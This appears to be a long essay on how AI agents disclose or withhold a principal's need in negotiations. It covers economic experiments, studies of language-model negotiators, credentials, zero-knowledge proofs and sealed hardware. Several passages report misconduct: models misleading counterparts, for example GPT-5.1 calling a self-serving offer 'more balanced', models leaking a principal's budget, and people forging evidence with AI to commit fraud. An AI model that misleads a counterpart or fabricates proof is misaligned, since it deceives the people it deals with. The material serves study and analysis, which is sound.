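Every scientist so far has wanted to look needier, and the listener has known it. But a tenant who asks a landlord for a lower rent wants to look both poor and able to pay the lower rent. If the tenant's agent withholds a bank statement, it may be hiding either savings or debts.

In the computing example, suppose half of the scientists want as many hours as possible, while the other half pay for their hours out of their own budgets and want as few as possible. The listener cannot tell them apart. The first group shows large needs and hides small ones, and the second group does the reverse. The needs of the silent scientists average 50 hours, so a scientist who stays silent gets 50 hours. Half of the scientists stay silent, and unraveling never starts.

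When a buyer withholds a fact while haggling, the seller can usually work out which answer would weaken the buyer's position. A buyer who won't show an account balance is more likely to be hiding wealth than poverty, and one who won't name a moving date may be hiding a deadline. The seller has to consider each fact separately, because the same buyer wants to look both poor and unhurried.

A listener that can only say yes or no may grant requests it would refuse if it knew the exact need. Suppose the institute must lend its machine for the whole week or not at all, and wants to lend it only to scientists who need at least 75 hours. Every scientist who needs more than 50 could prove only that. Their average need is 75, which is barely enough, so the institute lends to all of them. A scientist who needs 55 hours gets the whole week, and one who needs 90 would gain nothing by proving more. The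 figures match an example from Shishkin and colleagues in which a seller reveals the quality of a product.

The institute could do better by reading "more than 50" as 51. Scientists above 75 would then have to prove it, and the rest would get nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the result depends on what each side expects of the other. Many decisions about need work this way, such as whether to waive a fee or extend a deadline. A listener can improve its outcome by announcing in advance what the evidence must show, so that a claimant who could meet that standard has no excuse for proving less.

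### How people treat silence

Even when all the other conditions hold, the pressure to disclose depends on the listener being suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which one player held private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses.

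How much senders withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to respond. Those expectations were accurate on average, so withholding was a sensible response to trusting receivers. If receivers give silent claimants the benefit of the doubt, claimants with small needs will learn to stay silent.

Speakers' choices alone can also stop unraveling. *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2015) reports an experiment that used a formula in place of human listeners' inferences from silence. According to Benndorf's doctoral thesis, *Privacy and Economics*, which includes the study, 204 participants in Berlin played 15 rounds in fixed groups of six. Each played a worker with a randomly assigned productivity. Workers could pay 100 units to reveal their productivity and earn that amount minus the fee. Those who concealed it earned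 the average productivity of all the workers who concealed theirs.

The groups played three markets with different sets of productivities, chosen so that one, three or five of the six workers should reveal theirs in equilibrium. Some groups were told that productivity was their health status and that they could buy a health certificate, while others saw productivity only as a number.

| Workers who should reveal | Predicted rate | Rate with health wording | Rate with neutral wording |
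|---|---|---|---|
| One of six | 16.7% | 18.8% | 17.6% |
| Three of six | 50.0% | 36.1% | 44.8% |
| Five of six | 83.3% | 53.0% | 61.8% |

Disclosure was common, but it fell well short of the prediction where the prediction was highest. Workers erred mostly by withholding information. With the health wording, workers who should have disclosed kept quiet in 34.2% of decisions, while those who should have kept quiet disclosed in only 6.2%. That wording may have made people more protective of the information, even though it was made up and unrelated to their real health.

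The workers who failed to disclose were in the middle and near the bottom. In the last market, the productivities were 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200. If everyone conceals, each worker earns the average, 483. The worker with 607 can earn 507 by revealing, so the decision is easy. The worker with 448 can earn only 348 by revealing, which is better than concealing only if the four workers above have all revealed and left an average of 324. With the neutral wording, 96% of the top workers revealed, but only 35% of those with 448 did. Some of those who concealed at 448 may not have worked this out, and others may have doubted that everyone above them would.

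The same three economists tested that explanation in *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning* (2025). They used the six productivities from the last market and made the reasoning easier in two ways. In some groups the fee was 28 units instead of 100, so three workers gained from revealing even if nobody else did. In some groups players could also watch one another's current choices for five minutes and change their own as often as they liked, though only the final choice counted.

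When the fee was high and players couldn't see the others' choices, 55% of the workers who should have revealed did so, much as in the earlier study. Disclosure rose to about 78% with the low fee alone. It was about 67% when players could see the others' choices but still faced the high fee, which was not a statistically significant rise. With both changes, it reached 95%.

These results suggest that pressure to disclose could be stronger among AI agents than it has been among people. An agent that already holds a digital record can send it with almost no effort, and it may be able to see what other claimants have shown. However, the formula in these experiments always applied the correct penalty for silence. Human buyers and employers often don't, and field studies that Benndorf and colleagues review have also found incomplete disclosure outside the laboratory. Business schools, for example,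 publicise the rankings in which they did well. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, all the healthy low-fat products in one study carried a label, but many of the unhealthy ones did not.

### Whether language models notice what is missing

An AI listener can treat a claimant's silence as evidence against the claim only if it notices that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu et al., 2025) found that language models were poor at detecting information left out of a text. They did worse when less was missing, and models that reason at length before answering often produced reasoning three times as long as the document. Performance improved substantially when a visible placeholder marked each gap. A likely explanation is that language models process input by attending to the words in it, and a gap contains no words to attend to.

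Those models are now old, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that check AI-written clinical notes for errors. An omission, unlike a false statement, leaves no text for the checker to point to. A verification panel upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Some of that difference may arise because omissions are harder to judge, since people can disagree about what a note should contain.

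Placeholders can't help a checker whose whole task is to find what is missing. A listener that hears claims of need can often do better by deciding beforehand which documents someone in the claimant's position would normally have, and then looking for each one. An application form works the same way, since an empty box is easier to notice than a fact nobody mentioned. In the clinical study, an automated search for better instructions produced a similar solution, which had the checker work through a list.

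Once the listener notices a gap, it has to decide what the gap means. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests part of this skill. Models receive evidence that omits a fact and must say whether the omission justifies a negative answer or leaves the matter unknown. If a complete list of a clinic's patients omits a name, that person is not a patient there, but if the list is partial, the person might be. Dye's argument depends on the same distinction, here between a claimant who would have had proof and one who might not. Besides judging whether a record is complete, a negotiating listener has to ask who gains from the silence.

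Evidence from bargaining agents is less direct. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers with low demand disclosed it more often, as theory would suggest, because they wanted sellers to tell them apart from buyers with high demand. The latter more often withheld their demand or gave a misleading impression of it.

The buyers could not prove their demand, however, so the argument for unraveling did not apply to them. Nor did it apply in the haggling experiment of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, where agents could talk about their price limits but not prove them. A direct test would give some claimants a document that the listener can check, then measure how much the listener discounts the claims of those who don't produce one. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) includes such a measure, called pessimism, in a game where agents can leave out facts that a listener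 could have checked.

### When disclosure stops being voluntary

If listeners do learn to read silence as bad news, a right to keep quiet may be worth little. Benndorf and colleagues quote a 2014 prediction by the economist George Akerlof about car insurance with an optional GPS tracker. Careful drivers would accept the tracker first, hoping for lower premiums. Insurers would then conclude that the remaining drivers were worse risks and charge them more, until people who refused the tracker might be unable to get insurance at all.

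The legal scholar Scott Peppet raised this worry about privacy in 2011. As Benndorf summarises the argument, some people always benefit from disclosing, and their disclosure puts pressure on everyone else. Applicants for jobs and flats in the United States could already use online services to supply verified drug tests and criminal records. Some of Apple's suppliers screened workers with health and pregnancy tests. A worker's consent to such a test means little if refusing counts against them.

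In the experimental market with five predicted disclosures, each of the six workers earns 483 if all of them conceal. If five reveal, the six earn 507, 482, 451, 410, 348 and 200. Only the most productive worker gains, and the group loses 500 units to fees. The other four who reveal each make their best choice given what the rest are doing, but they still earn less than if nobody had been able to reveal anything.

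A law that forbids listeners to ask does not solve this problem. In the computing example, the scientists showed the institute the queue without being asked. Peppet's argument implies that the law may have to forbid listeners to use the information, however they get it. Benndorf's example is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which the United States passed in 2008 to stop insurers from using genetic information. If an insurer obeys such a ban, a customer gains nothing by proving that their genes are favourable, and the insurer has no reason to suspect a customer who stays silent.

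There is also an economic case for bans. Hermalin and Katz argued in 2006 that stopping unraveling can leave people better off on average, because they no longer spend money on proof. The argument is strongest where disclosure only changes who gets what, as in the laboratory market, where paying for a certificate made nobody more productive.

The case for a ban on proof is weaker where people share a supply according to need. A ban on genetic information in insurance protects people likely to fall ill, who would otherwise pay more or go without cover, but a ban on proof of computing needs would hurt the scientists who need the most. The institute would have to grant everyone 50 hours again, so a scientist who needs 90 would lose 40 hours of necessary work while one who needs 10 would have 40 to spare. Haggling is different because the seller may also use proof of what a buyer can pay to decide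 how much to charge.

A narrower rule could keep much of the benefit. The institute could consider signed job queues but not medical records, even when scientists offer them. Scientists could still prove how many hours they need. A scientist who needed those hours because of an illness could keep the illness private, and the listener would have no reason to treat that silence as a sign of a smaller need.

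## How a disclosed need can be used against its owner

The institute in the computing example grants the hours when it sees proof of a need, but a landlord who sees proof that a tenant must move by Friday may hold out for more rent. A truthful agent can therefore have good reason to keep its principal's need private.

In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2023), Ali, Lewis and Vasserman work out how much a buyer can lose in this way. One seller has an item that costs nothing to supply. The most the buyer would pay for it, called the buyer's value, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Greater need raises this value, but so does having more money. The seller names a price, and the buyer takes it or leaves it.

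If the seller knows nothing more, a buyer accepts a price of p dollars with probability (100 − p)/100. The seller's average profit is p × (100 − p)/100, which is highest at a price of $50. Half of all buyers then buy and gain $25 each on average, so the average gain over all buyers is $12.50. The other half go without, although nearly all of them would have paid something for an item that costs nothing to supply.

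If buyers prove exactly how much an item is worth to them, the seller charges each of them that amount. Everyone now gets the item, but a buyer who pays $80 for something worth $80 to them is no better off than before.

Buyers are no better off when they can choose between proving their exact value and staying silent, a choice like allowing or refusing tracking on a website. Anyone whose value is above the price for silent buyers will stay silent, because proving it would let the seller charge them their full value. The silent group therefore always includes the buyers with the highest values, and the seller's best price for such a group is never below $50. Buyers may even gain nothing, whether or not they disclose, if the seller takes silence as a sign of a $100 value and charges silent buyers $100.

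### Proving only part of the truth

Buyers can gain from proof that is less precise. Suppose that everyone whose value is at most $50 has a card that shows this, much as a student card suggests a small budget. The seller's best price for cardholders is $25, so those with values between $25 and $50 now buy the item. Buyers without a card have values from $50 to $100, and the seller's best price for them is still $50. No buyer is worse off, and the seller earns more because it sells more.

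A second card could prove "at most $25", a third "at most $12.50", and so on. A buyer with a value of $40 would show the first card and pay $25, while one with a value of $20 would show the second and pay $12.50. As more cards are added, the share of buyers who make a purchase approaches 100%.

| What buyers prove | Price | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |
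| "At most $50" | $50 or $25 | $15.63 | $31.25 |
| "At most $50", "at most $25" and so on | $50, $25, $12.50 and so on | $16.67 | $33.33 |
| Their exact value | Their value | $0 | $50.00 |

The buyers in each group have no reason to prove anything more exact, so the unraveling that made the scientists disclose everything never starts. A seller charges $50 both to a buyer known to have a value of exactly $50 and to a group with values from $50 to $100, so the buyer at the bottom of that group gains nothing by proving its exact value. If a buyer in a lower group offers an unexpected proof, such as "at most $40", the seller can assume that the value is exactly $40 and charge that.

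All the extra gains in the table go to buyers with low values. A buyer desperate enough to pay $90 still pays $50 in the first three cases and can prove nothing that would lower the price. When haggling with a single seller, an agent can profit from proving that its principal has little money or only a mild interest, but not from proving a great need.

Buyers can make use of more of their information when sellers compete. In another example from Ali and colleagues, two sellers are at opposite ends of a town, and a buyer must buy from one of them. In dollar terms, travelling from one end to the other costs $20. When neither seller knows where the buyer lives, each charges $20. If buyers can prove their address to either seller, a buyer who lives close to one seller proves it only to the distant one, which cuts its price to its cost of zero to win the sale. The nearby seller can guess from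 the buyer's silence that they live close by, but it has to compete with that offer and charges $10. Buyers nearer the middle tell both sellers and pay less than $10. A buyer who depends heavily on one seller therefore does better to hide this from that seller and reveal it to the rival.

### Rules made in advance and unpredictable outcomes

A buyer might also choose a disclosure rule before learning their own value. Glode, Opp and Zhang (2018), in *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions*, mainly study buyers who cannot depart from the rule later, much as a firm's software might automatically share stock levels with a supplier. In one of their examples, the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $100 to $200. If the item is worth $60 to the seller and the buyer discloses nothing, the seller charges $130, and the deal fails 30% of the time even though the buyer always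 values the item more than the seller does.

Suppose the buyer always proves whether its value is above or below $130. If it is above, the seller still charges $130. If it is below, the seller does best by charging $100, which every buyer accepts. The buyer's average gain rises from $24.50 to $29, and the seller's from $49 to $61.

Glode and colleagues prove that whenever a buyer's silence would cause some worthwhile deals to fail, the buyer does best with a disclosure rule that reveals some of its private information but not all of it, and every worthwhile deal then goes through. That private information is the buyer's only source of gain, because the seller sets the price. A person could give an AI agent such a rule as a standing instruction, but the seller would need a way to check the agent's statements, and the agent would have to follow the rule even when it could gain by breaking it.

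Without a binding rule, it is hard to predict how much buyers will reveal. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) shows that full, partial and no disclosure can all be equilibria when revealing everything never benefits the person who reveals it. In the first pricing example, the buyer's average gain could be anything from zero to nearly $25. Gains above $16.67 require more unusual proofs that lump separate ranges of values together. The seller always earns at least the $25 it would make without disclosure.

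If sellers expect complete records and treat anything less with suspicion, buyers can end up worse off than if nobody could prove anything. When buyers have even a slight preference for telling the whole truth, every worthwhile sale goes through, but the seller may still take nearly all the gain. The three economists suggest that government agencies and intermediaries could steer buyers and sellers towards a better equilibrium. A marketplace for AI agents might do this by accepting proof of a broad income band and refusing to pass on full bank statements.

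### What language models do with exact values

The pricing examples assume a seller that calculates its best price. *Who Should Know What?* tested how ten language models respond when they learn more about the other side. Copies of the same model traded with one another in three kinds of market, with instructions to maximise their own gains. At the lowest level of information, each agent knew only its own values or costs. At the middle level it also received a rough fact about the others, usually a ranking, and at the highest level, their exact figures.

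One market was an auction with three buyers and three sellers, each trading a single unit. All six named a price at the same moment and could not revise it. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In another market, two agents negotiated a swap of goods in up to eight messages. The table shows the share of the possible gains that some of the models achieved.

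| Market and model | With rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction, GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Swapping, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swapping, GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Swapping, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Swapping, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

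The auctions went wrong because the agents became greedier. If a buyer who would pay up to 80 and a seller with a cost of 20 know each other's figures, the seller may ask for 70 while the buyer offers 30, and they miss a deal that would have gained them 60 in total. With exact values, sellers asked for prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 would have captured over 99% of the possible gains if every profitable pair had traded. Auctions between different models also went worse with exact values in all six combinations that the researchers tried.

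The third market, in which one buyer and one seller haggled over a single item, is closest to the pricing example. At the middle level of information, the agents knew only whether a deal was possible. When two messages were allowed, the first agent named a price and the second could only accept or reject it. GPT-5.1 sellers who went first took 68.8% of the gain in completed deals when they knew only that a deal was possible, and 97.3% when both sides knew both figures. When both sides knew both figures but the buyer went first, the seller kept 0.4%.

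Longer haggling usually protected the side that went second. With six messages and exact figures, GPT-5.1 sellers got 74.5% of the gain when they went first and 32.6% when they went second, but Grok 4.7 sellers who went first still took 98.7%. Seven of the ten models still scored better with exact figures at this length, on a measure that rewards both reaching a deal and dividing the gain evenly. A known limit is therefore most dangerous to a principal whose agent cannot make a counteroffer.

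### Why a ranking was often enough

In the swapping market, an agent that describes its need exactly can end up worse off for it. In one arrangement, agent A has two units of good X and one of good Y, while agent B has one X and two Y. Each X is worth 45 to A and 95 to B. Each Y is worth 55 to A and 5 to B. If they swap two X for two Y, A gains 20 and B gains 180.

Agent A can do better by offering one X for two Y. A then gains 65 and B still gains 85, so B may well accept, but their total gain falls from 200 to 150. If A knows only that B prefers X, it can propose the full swap but doesn't know how much it can demand. From the exact values, A learns that B badly wants X and would give up its Y for almost nothing.

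Several models used exact values in this way. When the agent that spoke second had more to gain from lopsided offers, GPT-6 Sol averaged 1.50 counteroffers per negotiation that raised its own gain but lowered the total, up from 0.63 with rankings. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, but the first agent's fell by 22.5%. But Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had missed good swaps when they had only rankings, and exact values helped them more than greedier offers hurt them.

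Rankings were not enough when the agents had more goods to trade. In the markets with two goods, the agents could reach the best deal by each handing over everything the other preferred. In a smaller test with ten goods, the same kind of swap achieved only 43–72% of the possible gains, because some transfers were worth less to the receiver than to the giver. The agents needed to know how much each good mattered, and exact values improved the results of nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

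A family that needs a few things can therefore often let its agent say which matters most and keep the amounts private. A listener can also sometimes believe a ranking without proof, as in the earlier example of water and firewood. When the needs are many and complicated, it may be better to give the details to a neutral party. The researchers tried this with four models, using another copy of the same model as a mediator that proposed swaps to maximise the total gain. The mediator came close to the maximum when it had exact values, whereas agents negotiating directly in the same markets did worse with exact values than with rankings.

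In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the information, and it was always true. The agents did not decide which facts to disclose, and in most tests both sides learned the same amount about each other. A principal could fare worse if only its side discloses. But in some of the haggling where only one agent had exact figures, the informed agent still got less than the uninformed one because it went second.

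### Training agents to withhold

An agent that understands how a disclosed need can be exploited still has to withhold it when the other side asks directly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tested whether language models do so. Each test case lists facts that the agent must share to complete its task and facts that the other side could exploit. In a rental negotiation, for example, the agent has to describe the flat its principal wants but should not reveal the highest rent the principal would pay. In a dispute over compensation, it should hide any financial distress that would push the principal to settle quickly.

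The researchers then trained three small models to withhold such facts. After each reply, another model played the other side and guessed the private facts from the conversation. A separate model compared those guesses with the truth and scored the leakage, giving more weight to the most damaging facts. It also scored how far the reply advanced the task. The reward was the task score minus half the leakage score, so a model could not get a high reward by refusing to talk.

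| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |

Larger models without this training leaked less, but Claude Opus 4.8 still scored 11.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 19.3%. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 revealed its user's budget. The trained models mostly failed by adding unrequested supporting facts to legitimate requests. This is a natural mistake for an agent with a true claim of need, since the details that make a hardship convincing are often the ones a seller can exploit.

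Models could also learn to hide facts by lying about them. To check for this, Huang and colleagues sampled 500 replies from each model before and after training. A language model flagged false or misleading statements, and people reviewed the flags. Such statements appeared in at most 3.1% of replies, at similar rates before and after training. In the grocery-haggling experiment described earlier, training a small model for profit alone lowered its honesty score. The two studies used different models and measures, but they suggest that the effect of training on honesty depends on whether it rewards protecting particular facts or simply winning.

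The test cases leave out the hardest problem for a claim of need, because Huang and colleagues built them so that the agent never has to reveal an exploitable fact to complete its task. A tenant who asks for lower rent because of debts has to reveal one, since the debts are both the reason for the request and a sign that the tenant can't afford to lose the flat. The tenant's agent must decide whether this landlord is more likely to sympathize or to exploit the tenant's position, and training on cases where it can keep such facts private gives it little practice at that.

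Refusing to disclose a need can also reveal it. If an agent says "there's no rush" whenever this is true, a landlord who has dealt with it before will read a refusal to discuss timing as a sign of a deadline. To protect principals who are in a hurry, the agent has to refuse every time, even for those who would benefit from saying they can wait. The simulated opponent in *Loyal Agents* saw only the current conversation, so the leakage scores don't measure what a landlord could learn from an agent's behavior across negotiations.

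### Where withholding becomes misleading

Huang and colleagues require truthfulness but leave open where acceptable vagueness ends and deception begins. They note that ethics and law have not settled this question either. For example, a landlord might ask a tenant's agent whether the tenant has other options, when four other landlords have already turned the tenant down. It would be a lie for the agent to say that the tenant has another offer, but if it replies that it can't discuss this, the landlord knows that some information is missing and can allow for that.

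The reply "We've looked at four other flats this month" is harder to classify. Every word is true, but the landlord will probably conclude that the tenant has alternatives, and the agent has no other reason to mention the flats. A refusal to answer works by leaving the landlord uncertain, whereas this reply works only if the landlord comes to believe something false. It is therefore reasonable to group the reply with lying, which means an agent can't show that it was honest by pointing out that each of its sentences was accurate.

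Partial proof is sometimes misleading. A card that shows "at most $50" doesn't mislead a seller, who can see that it gives only an upper limit. But a statement from a tenant's overdrawn account misleads a landlord who takes it for the tenant's whole finances, if the agent hasn't mentioned a savings account. The agent could avoid this by saying that the statement covers only one account.

Agents can also mislead by misdescribing the deal itself. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?*, GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised GPT-5.1's share of the gain from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they reached a more even deal. A listener that knows the values can catch such a claim with arithmetic, but it can't detect a false impression of the claimant's circumstances that way.

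How much an agent may withhold also depends on what the listener is entitled to expect. Each side in a haggle normally assumes the other is keeping its limits private, so silence about a budget deceives nobody. A food bank that divides its supplies by need relies on fuller answers. If a family's agent describes the family's debts but leaves out its savings, the family may receive food that would otherwise have gone to someone hungrier. An agent that has learned to guard its principal's finances in every conversation would negotiate well, but it would be unfair to other applicants when it applied for aid.

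The law sometimes requires disclosure even when it is damaging. A visa application, for example, may require the applicant to report earlier refusals. Huang and colleagues hold that such duties come before loyalty to the principal, and they excluded these cases from their training and tests. Their results therefore don't show whether a model trained to withhold information would still disclose what it must. They call for a separate test of this and suggest that developers could meanwhile enforce required disclosures through the software that runs the agent, rather than rely on the model's training.

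## Proving a need while keeping other facts private

An agent could try to prove its principal's hardship by uploading a letter or a photograph, after blacking out anything the other side could exploit. Such uploads used to be some evidence because few people could fake them well. AI has made faking easy, and in cases from 2025 and 2026 people did it to claim both damage and hardship.

### When anyone can forge the evidence

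In November 2025, a shopper in southern China bought eight live crabs online and sent the seller, Gao, photos and videos that seemed to show six of them dead. Gao refunded 195 yuan ($27), as Li Lei (2025) reports in *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim*. Afterward, she noticed that one video showed two males and four females, while another showed three of each. Police found that the buyer had used AI to make a video, and detained them for eight days. *AI Image Scams Are Rife* (Xiao Jieyu, 2026) describes a man who obtained more than 100 refunds with AI images of rotten durians and other expensive fruit, then resold the fruit. A court in Hunan convicted him of fraud.

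The same trick works for claims of hardship. In October 2026, Shanghai police detained a man named Jiang on suspicion of defrauding three friends of more than 1.7 million yuan (about $240,000). *Man Uses AI-Generated Video to Claim "Father Died of Cancer"* (Li Shuzheng, 2026) reports that he told them his father had cancer and later that his father had died, and supported the story with an AI-generated video of his father gravely ill in bed. Jiang admitted to police that he had made up every reason he gave for borrowing and had lost the money on shares. Police uncovered the lie through his bank transfers, not the video. When they compared the transfers with his chat messages, they saw that the money had not gone where he said.

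A listener that asks for more documents may only get more forgeries. In February 2026, two men pleaded guilty to defrauding a Minnesota housing-support programme of about $3.5 million. According to the IRS's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud* (2026), they used AI to create fake records when insurance companies questioned them. The trade publication Practical Ecommerce warns that refund fraudsters can fabricate shipping records and chats in which a merchant appears to approve the refund.

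Listeners often can't tell whether an image is forged. China Daily (2025) reports that one platform told a Chinese seller it could not determine whether buyers' images were AI-generated, and that the sum was too small for a fraud case. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Airbnb at first told a guest to pay a host more than £5,000 for damage, based on photos that the guest believed AI had altered. Somebody became suspicious in all these cases, so they provide little evidence of how many forgeries succeed.

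Suppose half of all claims are true, and that 90% of honest claimants but only 9% of liars can produce a convincing photo. A claim with a photo is then true 91% of the time, and a claim without one about 10% of the time. If AI lets 90% of liars produce a convincing photo too, both figures become 50%, and the listener learns nothing from whether a claim comes with a photo.

Some sellers demand proof that is harder to fake. Li Lei describes a shoe seller who asked a customer to cut up the shoes on camera. The customer first sent what looked like an AI-generated clip and took the shoes apart only when the seller insisted. But better video models will weaken this test too. Checking who vouches for a document is a more lasting approach than judging how convincing it looks.

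### Proving one line of a tax record

A credential is a statement about a person that an issuer, such as a hospital or tax office, has digitally signed. The issuer signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes a single digit of the statement, the check fails. An image generator can copy a letterhead, but it cannot produce the signature without the secret key.

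Suppose a landlord offers a lower rent to anyone who earned less than €20,000 last year. One applicant earned €18,400 and has a signed tax record that shows this, along with her address, date of birth and employer. Her agent could send the whole record, but the landlord needs only one fact from it. Selective disclosure means proving that fact without showing the rest.

A common method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the text. The tax office adds a long random number to each line of the record, computes a fingerprint of each combined line, and signs the list of fingerprints. To prove her income, the applicant's agent sends the income line, its random number and the signed list. The landlord's agent recomputes the fingerprint and finds it on the list, but learns nothing about the other lines. If the tax office had not added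 the random numbers, the landlord's agent could quickly compute the fingerprint of every possible entry for a hidden line and see which one matched.

This method still reveals that she earned exactly €18,400. The tax office could add the line "below €20,000", but it would have to anticipate every threshold a listener might use. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing the listener that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

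The applicant's agent starts by locking her income, x, inside a commitment, a coded number that the landlord can't read and she can't change. It proves that x matches the income in the signed record. It must then show that 19,999 − x is not negative. In her case the difference is 1,599, which in binary is 11000111111. The agent pads this to 15 binary digits, locks each digit in its own commitment, and proves two things: that every digit is 0 or 1, and that

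19,999 − x = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 16,384b₁₄

where b₀ to b₁₄ are the digits. Commitments of this kind allow addition and multiplication by known numbers while the contents stay locked, so the landlord's software can check the equation without seeing any digit. The checks include random challenges that an agent with a false statement would have almost no chance of answering. If she had earned €25,000, the difference would be −5,001. No set of zeros and ones adds up to a negative number, so she could not complete the proof.

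The proof system takes the tax office's signed record of the applicant's income and a threshold, and returns a "yes". The landlord has to trust the tax office to have recorded the right income and guarded its key, and has to trust the mathematics and the software, but need not trust the applicant or her agent. Her agent doesn't have to take her word for her income either, which helps when principals lie to their own agents.

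Repeated questions can reveal a figure that an agent is trying to keep private. Suppose a landlord's agent asks whether a tenant's income is below €20,000, €10,000, €15,000, €17,500 and €18,750. If the answers are yes, no, no, no and yes, her income is between €17,500 and €18,750. About ten more questions would reveal it to the nearest euro. An agent therefore needs a limit on how many of these questions it will answer, as well as a rule against giving the figure.

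A more basic difficulty is that some evidence works in only one direction. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models characteristics that people can hide or understate but cannot counterfeit. It writes τ ⪰ τ̂ when someone whose true circumstances are τ can support a claim to be in circumstances τ̂. All the claims that a person can support make up their claim set:

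C(τ) = {τ̂ : τ ⪰ τ̂}

Someone with two jobs that pay €15,000 each can show one signed payslip and pass as earning €15,000, but someone with only one of those jobs can't pass as earning €30,000. Payslips and bank statements are therefore better evidence of wealth than of poverty. To prove a low income, a claimant needs a document from an issuer that knows about all of their income. A tax office comes close, though it misses undeclared cash, which a random audit might find.

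The proof also doesn't cover anything that has happened since the tax office signed the record, so someone who earned €40,000 last year and lost their job yesterday fails the landlord's test. Someone with large savings still passes if their income was low. People can also lend their credentials. Issuers make this harder by tying a credential to a key locked inside one phone, but the owner can still lend the phone.

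### What a listener may request from a European wallet

The European Union is building credentials like these into national systems. Its 2024 regulation on digital identity requires every member state to offer a free digital wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that stores credentials and presents them when the owner agrees. Some countries started early. Italy's public-services app, for example, has held digital disability cards since late 2024. Germany planned to launch its wallet in January 2027. Banks, telecoms firms and many other companies that must authenticate customers online have until December 2027 to accept the wallets.

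The regulation also requires listeners to register before they request data from people's wallets. They must list the data they intend to request, and they may not request anything else. This would make it harder for a landlord to try one income threshold after another. Owners can look up past requests in the wallet and report suspicious ones to a data protection authority. Unless the law requires a person's identity, listeners must accept a pseudonym.

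Use of the wallet is voluntary, and services may not disadvantage people who go without one. This goes further than a ban on asking for proof, which would still let people volunteer it. But the rule does not clearly protect people who have a wallet and lack a particular credential. If a landlord gives a discount for proof of low income, a poor tenant whose tax office issues no such proof still pays full rent.

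That tenant may be a common case. The regulation lists the personal data that issuers must be able to check against public records, including age, address, family composition and qualifications. Income is not on the list, so the proof above depends on what each country chooses to offer. The regulation also encourages zero-knowledge proofs but does not require them, and the wallets' standard formats use signed fingerprints. Two landlords who receive the same signed list could tell they are dealing with the same person, unless the wallet uses a fresh copy each time.

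These limits don't apply to what an agent volunteers in conversation. Even if a wallet withholds a tax record, the agent using it can tell the landlord about its principal's debts.

### Bargaining inside sealed hardware

Yes-or-no proofs work for facts that an issuer has already recorded. Establishing other needs takes a conversation, for example about which flats a family could manage in and what would happen if it had to wait. Two agents could hold that conversation inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

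Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *NDAI Agreements* as a way to sell inventions. An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but may have no reason to pay after seeing it. As Bottazzi and Park (2026) describe the arrangement in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, the two sides' AI agents negotiate inside the sealed environment. The program releases the contract if they agree; otherwise, it releases nothing and deletes the conversation. Unlike human negotiators, these agents can forget what they have heard, so the inventor's agent can safely reveal the whole idea.

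Each side also needs to know that the right program is running. The hardware provides an attestation, which contains a fingerprint of the program and a signature made with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. Either side can compare the fingerprint with that of the program they agreed to use.

The agents' instructions and documents go into a trusted execution environment (TEE), and either an agreement or nothing comes out. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the program and anyone with physical access to the machine. Physical access is a weakness. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from servers, and those keys would let an attacker forge attestations.

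Deleting the conversation protects an invention better than it protects a need, because an investor would steal an idea after the talks, while a landlord can exploit a deadline during them. If the tenant's agent reveals that the tenant must move by Friday, the landlord's agent can ask for €200 more in rent inside the sealed environment, and the higher rent stays in the agreement after the conversation is deleted. The landlord may even infer the deadline from the tenant's willingness to pay that much.

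Sealed hardware is more useful when the listener wants to share a supply according to need. The institute that divides up computing time could let an agent read a scientist's medical records inside the hardware and release only the number of hours granted. A grant of 90 hours would still suggest a large need, but it wouldn't reveal the reason. Sealing the hardware doesn't ensure that the records are true, so they would still need an issuer's signature.

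### Whether language models know when they are safe

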